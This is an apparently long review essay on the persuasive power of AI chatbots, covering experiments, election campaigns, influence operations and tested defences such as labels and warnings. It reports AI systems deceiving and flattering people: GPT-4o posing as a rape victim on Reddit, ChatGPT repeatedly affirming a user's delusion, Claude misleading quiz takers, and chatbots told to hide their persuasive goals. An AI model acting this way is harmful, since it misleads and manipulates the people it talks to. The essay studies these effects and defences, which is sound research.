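The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" in 2010 for the mental checks that protect people from being misinformed. They argued that communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers. Suppose a listener gains 3 points from believing a true message and loses 10 from believing a lie. Believing everything benefits the listener only if fewer than 3 in 13 messages, or about 23%, are lies. If lies were more common than that and listeners couldn't spot them, listeners would do better to ignore everyone, and nobody would gain by talking. People still talk and listen, so listeners must have some way to protect themselves. They judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the message fits what they already know.

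Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are much harder to fool than commonly thought, and that propaganda mostly works when it tells people what they were already inclined to believe. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions some facts that fit this view. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for extreme methods of manipulation without much success, though Barnes suspects it was badly run. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

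However, listening only had to be worthwhile on average for it to evolve. In the example, listeners still benefit overall if they believe every message and one in five is a lie. Barnes also limits the argument to short encounters with people the listener has no reason to trust. Friends and partners face much weaker checks, and an AI companion might too.

People may also misjudge AI because their checks evolved for dealing with humans. If a stranger answers a question with 600 well-informed words, we can reasonably assume that they know the subject and have gone to some trouble, but a language model can produce the same answer in seconds. A chatbot can also tell each user a different lie in private, so it may avoid the risk human liars face of being found out when their listeners compare notes.

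Checking a message against what you know works no matter who sent it, but only if you know enough. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly targets felt that the persuader had lied. Costello and colleagues accept that people are not generally gullible and that strong arguments move them more than weak ones, but they found that participants reported more trust in AI after it had argued for a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one.

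The same experiments suggest that people remain somewhat vigilant. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a conspiracy theory improved the posts considerably, while hearing the case for it had little effect. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they tell a researcher they believe.

The follow-up gives no sign that AI persuaded people only by overwhelming their defences with long, rapid messages that left little time to think of objections. Opinions formed with so little thought tend to fade quickly, so AI's effects should then have faded faster than those of human persuaders. But after five to ten months, 14% of AI's immediate effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'.

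### A prediction about trained humans

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think that chance causes a large "irreducible error" in both tasks, which skill cannot remove, and that humans are already close to the best possible performance.

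This reasoning suits forecasting better than persuasion. Chance limits how well anyone can predict a coin toss, but a persuader is trying to change the odds. Suppose each listener's opinion moves up or down by about 20 points for reasons nobody can foresee or control. One persuader could still move listeners by 5 points on average and another by 15. Chance makes a persuader's skill harder to measure, but it isn't evidence that trained humans are near the limit.

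The 2026 contest showed that text can change opinions more than trained humans had managed to, but Narayanan and Kapoor had made a narrower prediction.

| What the prediction is about | Opinion experiments | Donation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human persuaders | Yes | Yes |
| Especially teams of humans with simple automated tools | No | No |
| Getting people to act | No | Yes |
| An action against the person's own interest | No | Barely, since people gave up at most £1 |

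Their essay had already rejected a similar test, in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway. By that standard, a test with a £1 bonus hardly counts, so the 2026 results test a weaker prediction, and the original prediction could still turn out to be right.

The results count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They argued that human slowness is irrelevant to most real tasks, but in the contest it accounted for AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. They could reply that AI did no better than those debaters at equal speed, as we would expect if trained humans were near the limit in everything except speed. They also admitted that it was unclear how much to allow for humans' "limited patience", so an AI that won only because it never gave up might not prove them wrong.

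*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that events are already disproving both predictions. Its evidence on persuasion is the debate experiment with GPT-4 and news reports linking chatbots to suicides and to a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. People in the debates didn't have to give anything up. The reported cases involve terrible harm, but they don't establish how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a trained human would have had less influence. On forecasting, the reply reports that language models now outperform the median member of the public but still trail the best human forecasters by about 20%, which is compatible with the prediction.

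The ten-question quiz in which people earned money for correct answers is closer to a real test. Claude misled people more often than human persuaders did, and its victims acted against their own interest. But the human persuaders had no special training, and the victims didn't know they were giving anything up. If the prediction covers deception, a contest between AI and experienced fraudsters would test it. If it covers only sacrifices people make knowingly, the test would have to ask them for something like a month's wages.

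### Can anyone get much better at persuasion?

Some people in online discussions compare persuasion with games. Noughts and crosses has a low skill ceiling because two careful players will always draw. Chess has a very high one, and a few players can beat almost everyone else. Chess players can also learn from their mistakes because the game has fixed rules and clear results, but a politician who wins an election can't easily tell whether a speech, the economy or the weather made the difference. If persuaders can't learn what works, these people argue, nobody can become vastly better at it than everyone else.

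The human results in the 2026 contest fit this argument fairly well. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders' true effects within each group typically differed by only about 0.7 points. The experienced canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had won the online tournament, who moved people by 7.2 points. Two four-hour coaching sessions improved the debaters by only about 1 point, which could be chance. These small differences may show only how much a person can achieve in 15 minutes of typing. They can't show that humans had reached a limit on persuasion itself, because AI then beat them all.

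Noise can also make a large difference in skill look small. AI moved people by 13.9 points on average, while ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7. If individual shifts typically vary by 20 points around each average, someone who talked to the AI would move further than someone who talked to a member of the public only about 63% of the time. In chess, a player who scores 63% against another is rated about 90 points higher, while a world champion is rated more than 1,000 points above a typical club player. By this measure persuasion seems to leave little room for skill, even though the AI's average effect was about three times as large.

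Yet if each side talked to 1,000 people, the AI's average would almost certainly be higher. A politician who runs in five elections has too few results to separate skill from luck, but a company running a popular chatbot could have plenty. AI Futures Project estimates that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to get something useful about people from them. But an AI may learn little about persuasion from those conversations unless the company also measures what users believe before and after.

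### What ten words can do

Bryan Caplan claims that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. This suggests another limit, which is that words give a speaker only limited access to someone's mind, and a more intelligent speaker still has to rely on them.

A calculation gives some support to the idea of a limit. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word sequences, most of them gibberish. If their effects followed a bell curve, the best would be only about 14 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation were 1 point, even an intelligence that could test every sequence perfectly would gain only about 14 points over the average sequence.

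But the effects of messages needn't follow a bell curve. The ten words "Your son has been hurt, come to the school now" would make almost any parent leave work at once, because parents already care about their children and have reason to believe the message. Ten words wouldn't persuade Caplan because he has no existing wish that they could act on, and a longer message might fail for the same reason. So his example is better evidence that words work through what people already want and believe than that the channel is too narrow.

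Real persuaders can also use more than ten words. Someone who chats with an AI for half an hour a day, and spends half that time reading its replies, could read about 100,000 words a month. How much a persuader can say in a given time still matters when comparing AI with humans, as the speed limit in the 2026 contest showed.

### The difficulty of choosing the right facts

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, turns one kind of persuasion into a mathematical problem. The persuader has a set of facts F and chooses which of them to reveal. The target then updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If π is the target's probability, E is the claim to be established and p is the level of belief the persuader wants, the question is whether there is a subset R of F such that

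π(E | R) ≥ p

The problem is hard because facts can change each other's meaning. Suppose a murder has eight equally likely suspects, four servants and four guests, and a lawyer wants the jury to believe that a servant did it. The jury starts at 50%. The murderer was left-handed, which fits one servant and two guests, so this fact by itself lowers the jury's belief to 1 in 3. The murderer was also tall, which fits the same servant and the other two guests, so this fact by itself has the same effect. Together, the two facts leave only the servant and make the jury certain, but a lawyer who tested each fact separately would have left both out.

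With 40 facts there are about a trillion possible selections. The jury can easily check any one of them by crossing out the suspects who don't fit and seeing who is left. Wojtowicz argues that the problem is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no method can find one quickly in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

The published proof contains a mistake. It is meant to show that anyone who could solve the persuasion problem quickly could also solve exact cover, a puzzle where the goal is to find a group of sets that together contain everything without any two overlapping. The mistake is to assume that if no element is in every set, then no two sets overlap. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} are a counterexample, since no number is in all three but every pair shares one.

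The theorem is still true, because a similar argument works with set cover, another NP-complete puzzle, which asks whether some k of n sets together contain every item. Each item becomes a possibility in which the claim is false, and each set becomes a fact that rules out the items it contains. Each fact also counts against the claim by ruling out one possibility of its own in which the claim is true. There is one more false possibility, which no fact rules out. It is as likely as each true possibility, and each of the other false ones is n times as likely. If p is set at (n − k)/(n − k + 1), the persuader can reach it only by ruling out all the other false possibilities with at most k facts, which solves the puzzle.

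This result concerns how hard it is to find a persuasive message, and it doesn't limit how persuasive that message can be once found. In the murder example, two facts took the jury from 50% to certainty. Wojtowicz uses the theorem to explain why people can be persuaded even when all the information is public, since they could check an argument that they would never have found themselves. The theorem may also explain why law and other persuasive professions need so much skilled labour. If so, cheap AI labour could make persuasion more common.

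The theorem is also about the worst case. Some problems of this kind are easy. For example, a persuader who wants people to think that an average is high can simply report the highest measurements. Persuaders also rarely need the best possible selection, just a good enough one. In the hard cases, more computing power would help little, because trying every selection takes twice as long with each added fact. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about ten more facts. But a more intelligent AI might recognise good selections without trying them all.

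The problem also omits much of real persuasion. The persuader can't lie or build trust, and the target never wonders what the persuader left out.

### Bigger models and short messages

The most direct experimental evidence for a ceiling comes from the study of nearly 26,000 Americans that found diminishing returns to model size, published in its final form in 2025. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the study compared 24 models with between 70 million and about 300 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model wrote messages of about 200 words on policy issues such as immigration and healthcare. A message moved readers by 5.77 points on average, about as much as one written by a human. The researchers estimated that a model ten times the size of the largest ones might move readers by less than 1 additional point.

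Larger models were more persuasive mainly because their messages were more often coherent and on topic. When the researchers controlled for this, the relationship between size and persuasiveness disappeared.

This may mean that 200 words of political argument can't do much more. But nobody had trained these models to persuade, so the larger ones may have been capable of more persuasion than they showed. In the 2025 conversation experiments, the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size was larger than the gain expected from a tenfold increase in computing power. The finding is therefore good evidence that size alone won't add much to short messages, but only weak evidence against gains from better training or longer conversations.

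### From one message to months of contact

A ceiling on how far one message can move someone limits the total effect of repeated messages much less if most of the effect survives until the next message. If each message adds at most 7 points and 90% of the accumulated effect survives each time, the formula for repeated conversations gives a limit of 70 points. A persuader who can't write a better message might therefore achieve more by sending the next one sooner, at least until the arguments run out or the target loses patience.

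Long contact could also weaken the protections that limit the effect of a single message. Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year no longer treats it as a stranger, so the evolutionary argument applies less to them. An assistant that influences which news they read and which friends they see could gradually change the wishes and beliefs that its later messages appeal to. But a longer relationship also gives people more chances to catch the assistant in a lie or hear the other side.

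Barnes points out that human minds can be completely convinced of something despite overwhelming evidence against it, as happens with paranoia and some kinds of brain damage. She thinks it would be much harder to produce such conviction in a chosen belief. But she wonders whether people's sense of whom to trust might be easier to manipulate, and whether this is part of how cults work. A persuader who gained people's trust this way wouldn't need any single message to be exceptionally persuasive.

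## Do the experimental effects carry over to behaviour and to the world?

Even if nothing limits how far AI can change opinions, it may still fail to get anyone to act. Most of the experiments described so far measured the opinions people reported to researchers. A campaign needs people to sign petitions, donate or vote, and it has to get their attention first.

### Getting people to sign

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The two experiments collected 17,950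 responses from 14,779 people. The conversations took about seven minutes, and the researchers instructed the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

Talking to the persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. Unlike an attitude shift, this increase is measured in people, so the second result means about 20 extra signatures for every 100 people who talked to the AI.

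The AI argued for the petition and had less effect on other kinds of help. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the AI gave the organisation about 8 pence more than the control group, out of a bonus of between 50p and £4. Participants could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the AI group clicked about two more times. The difference in clicks came partly from one petition, about child poverty, and was not statistically significant without it.

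The second experiment compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the strategies that most raised support for the petition, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and a model free to mix all the strategies added 23.7.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the approaches that change minds best are also the ones that get people to act. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. With only eight strategies, however, the true correlation across strategies could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Another of their comparisons is more convincing. The more people felt they had learned from a given kind of conversation,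 the more it raised their support for the petition, with a correlation of at least 0.85 in both experiments, but there was no such pattern for signing.

Support rose mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who has always opposed nuclear weapons can hardly become more opposed, but may never have signed a petition against them.

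AI's lead over debaters and canvassers in changing opinions seemed to depend on how many facts it supplied. If facts do little to make people act, that lead is a poor guide to who would collect more signatures. AI did beat canvassers at raising small donations, but the researchers had rewritten its instructions for that purpose.

No group in the petition experiments received a plain request from a human or read a leaflet about the cause, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the AI's skill and how much from spending seven minutes on the subject. The researchers did review earlier petition experiments and found their own effects comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and often larger, though the earlier studies varied widely. Signing is also a small commitment that takes only a minute and brings some unwanted email.

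### Voters before an election

Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change support for real candidates before the 2024 US presidential election. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew that it would try to persuade them.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later. It puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point. Supporters of the opposing candidate moved most, but accounts differ on which candidate that was. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) gives a shift of 3.9 points for Trump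 supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives almost 4 points for Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump one.

The effects were larger in other votes. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. The shift on psychedelics may have been larger because few people had probably thought much about the issue, whereas most Americans had made up their minds about Donald Trump long before 2024.

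David Rand, a senior author of the research, said the chatbots changed how about 1 in 25 participants in the United States planned to vote, and about 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. A change of 1 in 25 would be more than enough to decide a close election if a campaign could give every voter the same six-minute conversation and its opponents did nothing similar. However, participants only reported their intentions, and nobody checked how they voted.

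The voter experiments also found little effect on people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, but in the petition experiments existing supporters supplied most of the extra signatures. Candidate ratings could therefore miss an effect on turnout, since a supporter who was going to stay at home can decide to vote without liking the candidate any more.

Discussing an election with a chatbot doesn't seem to change how people vote by itself. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters access to BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions from the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on whether they reported voting or on how they voted.

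### Texting voters

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion were as powerful as the experiments suggest, we should see its effects by now, and that we don't. One of his main examples is a campaign that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message in the 2026 midterm elections. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied.

Tadepalli takes the figure from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Reports from other campaigns suggest it is typical or even high. In April 2026 a group supporting a liberal candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that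 sells such chatbots, puts the reply rate at 5–10%. But he also mentions 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1%. Some people may have received several texts, which could explain part of the difference.

A low reply rate shows that it is hard to start a conversation, but not that AI is bad at persuading. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human nearly always writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over only if someone answers, so most voters who didn't reply were ignoring a message from a human. CBS News also describes campaigns that use the chatbots largely to find out what voters care about, and only sometimes to change their minds.

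The reply rate does limit what a campaign can achieve. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, AI moved people by 12.9 points straight after the conversation and by 1.9 points months later. If the 1.7% who reply to a text moved equally far and nobody else moved at all, the average shift across everyone the campaign contacted would be

0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.2 points straight afterwards

0.017 × 1.9 ≈ 0.03 points months later

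This calculation depends on several assumptions. People who answer a campaign's text may already support it or may want to argue, so they could be easier or harder to move than paid volunteers. The opening text might slightly influence people who read it and don't reply. The calculation also treats every reply as a full conversation. Tadepalli says only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, while Santalucia says 10–20% exchange ten or more texts. If only a fifth of those who replied got the full effect and the rest got none, the average immediate effect would fall to about 0.04 points.

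The 12.9 points also came from policy ratings, which are easier to change than votes. Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 17,000 reply. If 1 in 25 of those changed their intended vote in its favour, as in the American experiment, the campaign would gain 680 votes, which could decide a very close race, though many cheaper campaign methods could do the same.

### What an election result can show

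Tadepalli also cites the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. He argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans that polls would have partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about 4 points in key races.

Most of that money paid for advertisements whose pictures, voices or script came from AI. These differ from what the experiments tested because viewers can't argue with them. Labelling advertisements as AI-generated may also do harm. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which researchers added AI disclaimers to both real and fake videos, and voters became significantly more distrustful of the videos that carried one.

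An election is also a single result with many causes. If chatbots moved the people they contacted by 0.2 points on average, that would be a twentieth of the polling error, and nobody could separate it from the effects of the economy, the candidates and the weather. Even a much larger effect could be hidden if voters had other reasons to turn against the Republicans. And if the messages changed minds before the pollsters called, the polls would already include the effect, so it wouldn't appear as a gap between the polls and the result.

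The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion, but it would be a mistake to credit the AI assistant in Wisconsin just because the candidate it supported won easily. A campaign could measure its chatbot's effect by choosing at random which voters to text, then comparing turnout and survey answers between those it texted and those it didn't. Santalucia told NPR that his clients don't like to discuss their use of AI in public, so campaigns may already have run such tests without publishing the results.

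### Influence operations and Reddit

Foreign influence operations are a better test of motivation, because the people who run them are willing to lie. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024, which described five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread to real audiences. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

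These operations clearly failed, but they used AI that is now two years old, mostly to produce posts. *Can AI persuade us?*, by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, describes accounts linked to China that posted polarising messages on both sides of political arguments, so changing minds in one direction may not have been the aim. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. Similarly, Tadepalli says he sees many bots on Twitter and no sign that they persuade anyone, but he wouldn't recognise a bot that passed for a person.

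One experiment suggests that such bots can be persuasive. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post under several anonymous accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, whose users didn't know they were arguing with an AI. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users in how often they changed people's minds, well above the 78th percentile the model had reached in OpenAI's own test.

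The model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers didn't get consent from the people it argued with, and they abandoned the study after a backlash.

Linch finds how easily the model lied more informative than the percentile. He also thinks the study's unfairness makes it more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion will be unfair too. But the lies make it harder to judge how good the arguments were, because people may defer to someone who claims to have lived through what they are discussing. The setting also removed the obstacle that makes campaign texts fail, since people post on r/ChangeMyView to get replies. The result therefore shows that AI can be very persuasive outside the laboratory, at least where people have asked for an argument.

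### Influence that nobody intended

Some of the strongest effects of chatbots on people come from ordinary products that nobody designed to persuade. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area with no history of mental illness, who asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him that it was.

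Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that encouraged him, but he had formed his plan before he started talking to it.

Attachment is easier to observe than delusion. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. In response, the company restored GPT-4o for subscribers within days.

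In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates can't show how many of them would have been ill or lonely without ChatGPT.

These cases show that long contact can change someone's beliefs far more than a quarter of an hour does. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for more than 1,000 times as long as a typical participant in the 2026 contest talked to a persuader. The cases also show that influence doesn't require a persuader with a goal, a possibility Burtell and Woodside's definition allows for. Hinds and colleagues note that experiments have found milder effects of the same kind, in which talking to an AI shifts people's views even though its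 purpose isn't to persuade them.

But the chatbots in these stories mostly went along with ideas users brought to them. Strengthening a belief that someone already finds attractive is easier than giving a chosen person a chosen belief, and only the second would let an AI or its owner direct what people do. Newspapers also report the most extreme cases from an enormous number of users. These cases are good evidence that chatbots can harm some people badly, but give little idea of what would happen if a chatbot tried to convert an average user to a cause.

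### Attention as the bottleneck

Some writers are calm because AI persuasion has had few visible effects. Simon thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

He also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, and 10,000 without it. That is a real saving, but a campaign could also persuade that many people by raising more money. Hedrih (2026) adds in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that traditional methods still scale better.

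Linch estimates that AI is more persuasive than the median human but less persuasive than the median professional. He gives more weight to his overall impression of how little AI persuasion achieves outside experiments than to the experiments themselves, though with moderate uncertainty.

That estimate depends on his broad definition of persuasion, which includes capturing attention and building relationships. Simon treats getting attention as separate from persuading, so he can accept that AI out-persuades experienced campaigners in experiments and still doubt that it will matter much. The two hardly disagree about the facts. But the absence of visible effects could mean either that AI has limited ability to persuade or that few people have yet made a serious attempt to use it that way.

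The argument against worrying is weakest where people start the conversation themselves. A campaign has to interrupt a voter, but someone using an everyday assistant has already opened the app and asked a question. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports a survey finding that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and some chatbots recommend candidates when people ask. If half the adults in a country had a conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, the average shift across all adults would be about 6.5 points, around 30 times the figure for campaign texts.

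However, most of those users aren't asking about politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week. The estimate comes from a study commissioned by a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats. If about 130 million American adults use chatbots, that is one question a week for every 200 of them. The weekly number is still more than 20 times the total number of conversations that Santalucia's firm had reported by July. An assistant could also bring up politics unprompted. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gave Science News the example of someone who asks about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

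Reach alone isn't enough, as BallotBot showed. To move an election, assistants would have to favour one side consistently, and companies currently train them mainly to be helpful, so today's modest effects may be a poor guide to what a company or government could achieve if it tried to persuade people. The campaign chatbots are restricted too. The one in Wisconsin drew only on material from the group that deployed it, so it couldn't use the full range of information in a large model to find the argument most likely to persuade a particular voter. In the 2025 experiments, choosing each reply for its predicted effect made a small open model about 50% more persuasive. An assistant's owner could use the same method on people who already consult it every day, without having to text them first.

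## Which defences have been tested, and what did they achieve?

Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. In the AI group, 94.6% believed the label. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no detectable difference. Compared with no label, it could plausibly have reduced the effect by at most about 1.7 points.

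Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people have firm views, so that the label would have a good chance of making a difference. They suggest that a logical, factual argument is credible whoever wrote it, and that a label might reduce the persuasiveness of personal stories more.

People see a label while the AI is trying to persuade them. Other defences limit who can use a persuasive AI, train people to resist it, or make the model refuse.

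### What the AI is, and what it is trying to do

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Some people saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. Others saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

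| What people saw | Average change in rating, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The label gave people almost no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Learning the chatbot's goal roughly halved the chatbot's effect. People who knew the goal argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

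Participants had to complete two exchanges with the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many would have closed the window after reading the chatbot's instructions. The effect might also weaken as people get used to such notices. More importantly, this defence depends on the persuader's honesty, and a foreign influence operation won't publish its instructions. Even a legitimate campaign has a reason to resist a rule requiring disclosure, because people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

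A general warning can be given without the persuader's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. All participants then talked about politics with a model that was trying to change their views. The warning reduced the change in views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Telling people which side the model would take made no clear further difference.

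The estimate of "about half" may be too high. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed about 2.1 points of the average 8.4-point movement seen without a warning, or about a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, because a large percentage reduction on a topic where people hardly moved is only a small reduction in points.

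Warnings were also less effective against an AI selling products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them in five ways. They also asked participants which books the shop seemed to have promoted. The detection score is the average share of each person's guesses that were right, with anyone who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

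| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion, with the chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels together lowered the chatbot's success by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason for the small effect is that people had little to lose by following the advice. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were probably as good as the others, and a reader can know that a recommendation is paid for and still find the book appealing. By contrast, someone discussing politics usually has an existing opinion to defend.

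Hiding the chatbot's intent made its persuasion much harder to notice but reduced sales of sponsored books. Even with its intent hidden, the chatbot sold far more of them than ordinary search placement did.

### Does a warning block useful persuasion too?

Persuasion can also correct mistakes, so a defence that weakens all of it may do harm. Suppose 80 of every 100 persuasive conversations with chatbots move someone 10 points towards the truth, and the other 20 move someone 10 points away from it. The net gain is 600 points. A warning that halves every effect cuts the gain to 300, while a defence that halves only the misleading effects raises it from 600 to 700. If most conversations were misleading, the general warning would help, but the selective defence would still be better.

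The political experiments can't show whether warnings lead people to reject only bad arguments or good ones too, because they mostly concerned contested policies with reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI. That is encouraging, but someone can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a correct argument from it.

Costello and colleagues tested warnings more directly in their 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories, telling some believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points among those who were warned and by 10.9 points among those who thought the AI was neutral. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers estimated a probability of at least 97% that the conversations kept at least half their effect after a warning. A warning may therefore reduce the effect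 of good evidence less than that of a one-sided political case. But this warning mentioned only the AI's goal, while Orchinik and Rand's also mentioned bias and selective evidence, so the wording might explain the different results.

Labels may even backfire. The Debrief describes an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. The finding is about credibility rather than changes in opinion, but it is still a reason to test defences on true and false messages separately before making them compulsory.

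### A second AI on the user's side

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that warns users whenever it detects manipulation, rather than relying on one warning at the start to protect them for the whole conversation. A separate model checks each reply for five patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand, and an animated dog delivers the warnings.

Researchers tested a tool that warns people as soon as it detects manipulation by an AI. In the test, 150 people used an AI to plan a trip and research a work presentation, and the researchers had scripted manipulative behaviour into both tasks. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% with its warnings. When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either of the other figures.

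Participants could flag suspicious replies, but they rarely flagged manipulative ones, even with the tool, and 80% never did. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time. The warnings therefore seem to have changed what people did without making them much better at spotting manipulation. With only about 30 people per group, though, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than 18 percentage points.

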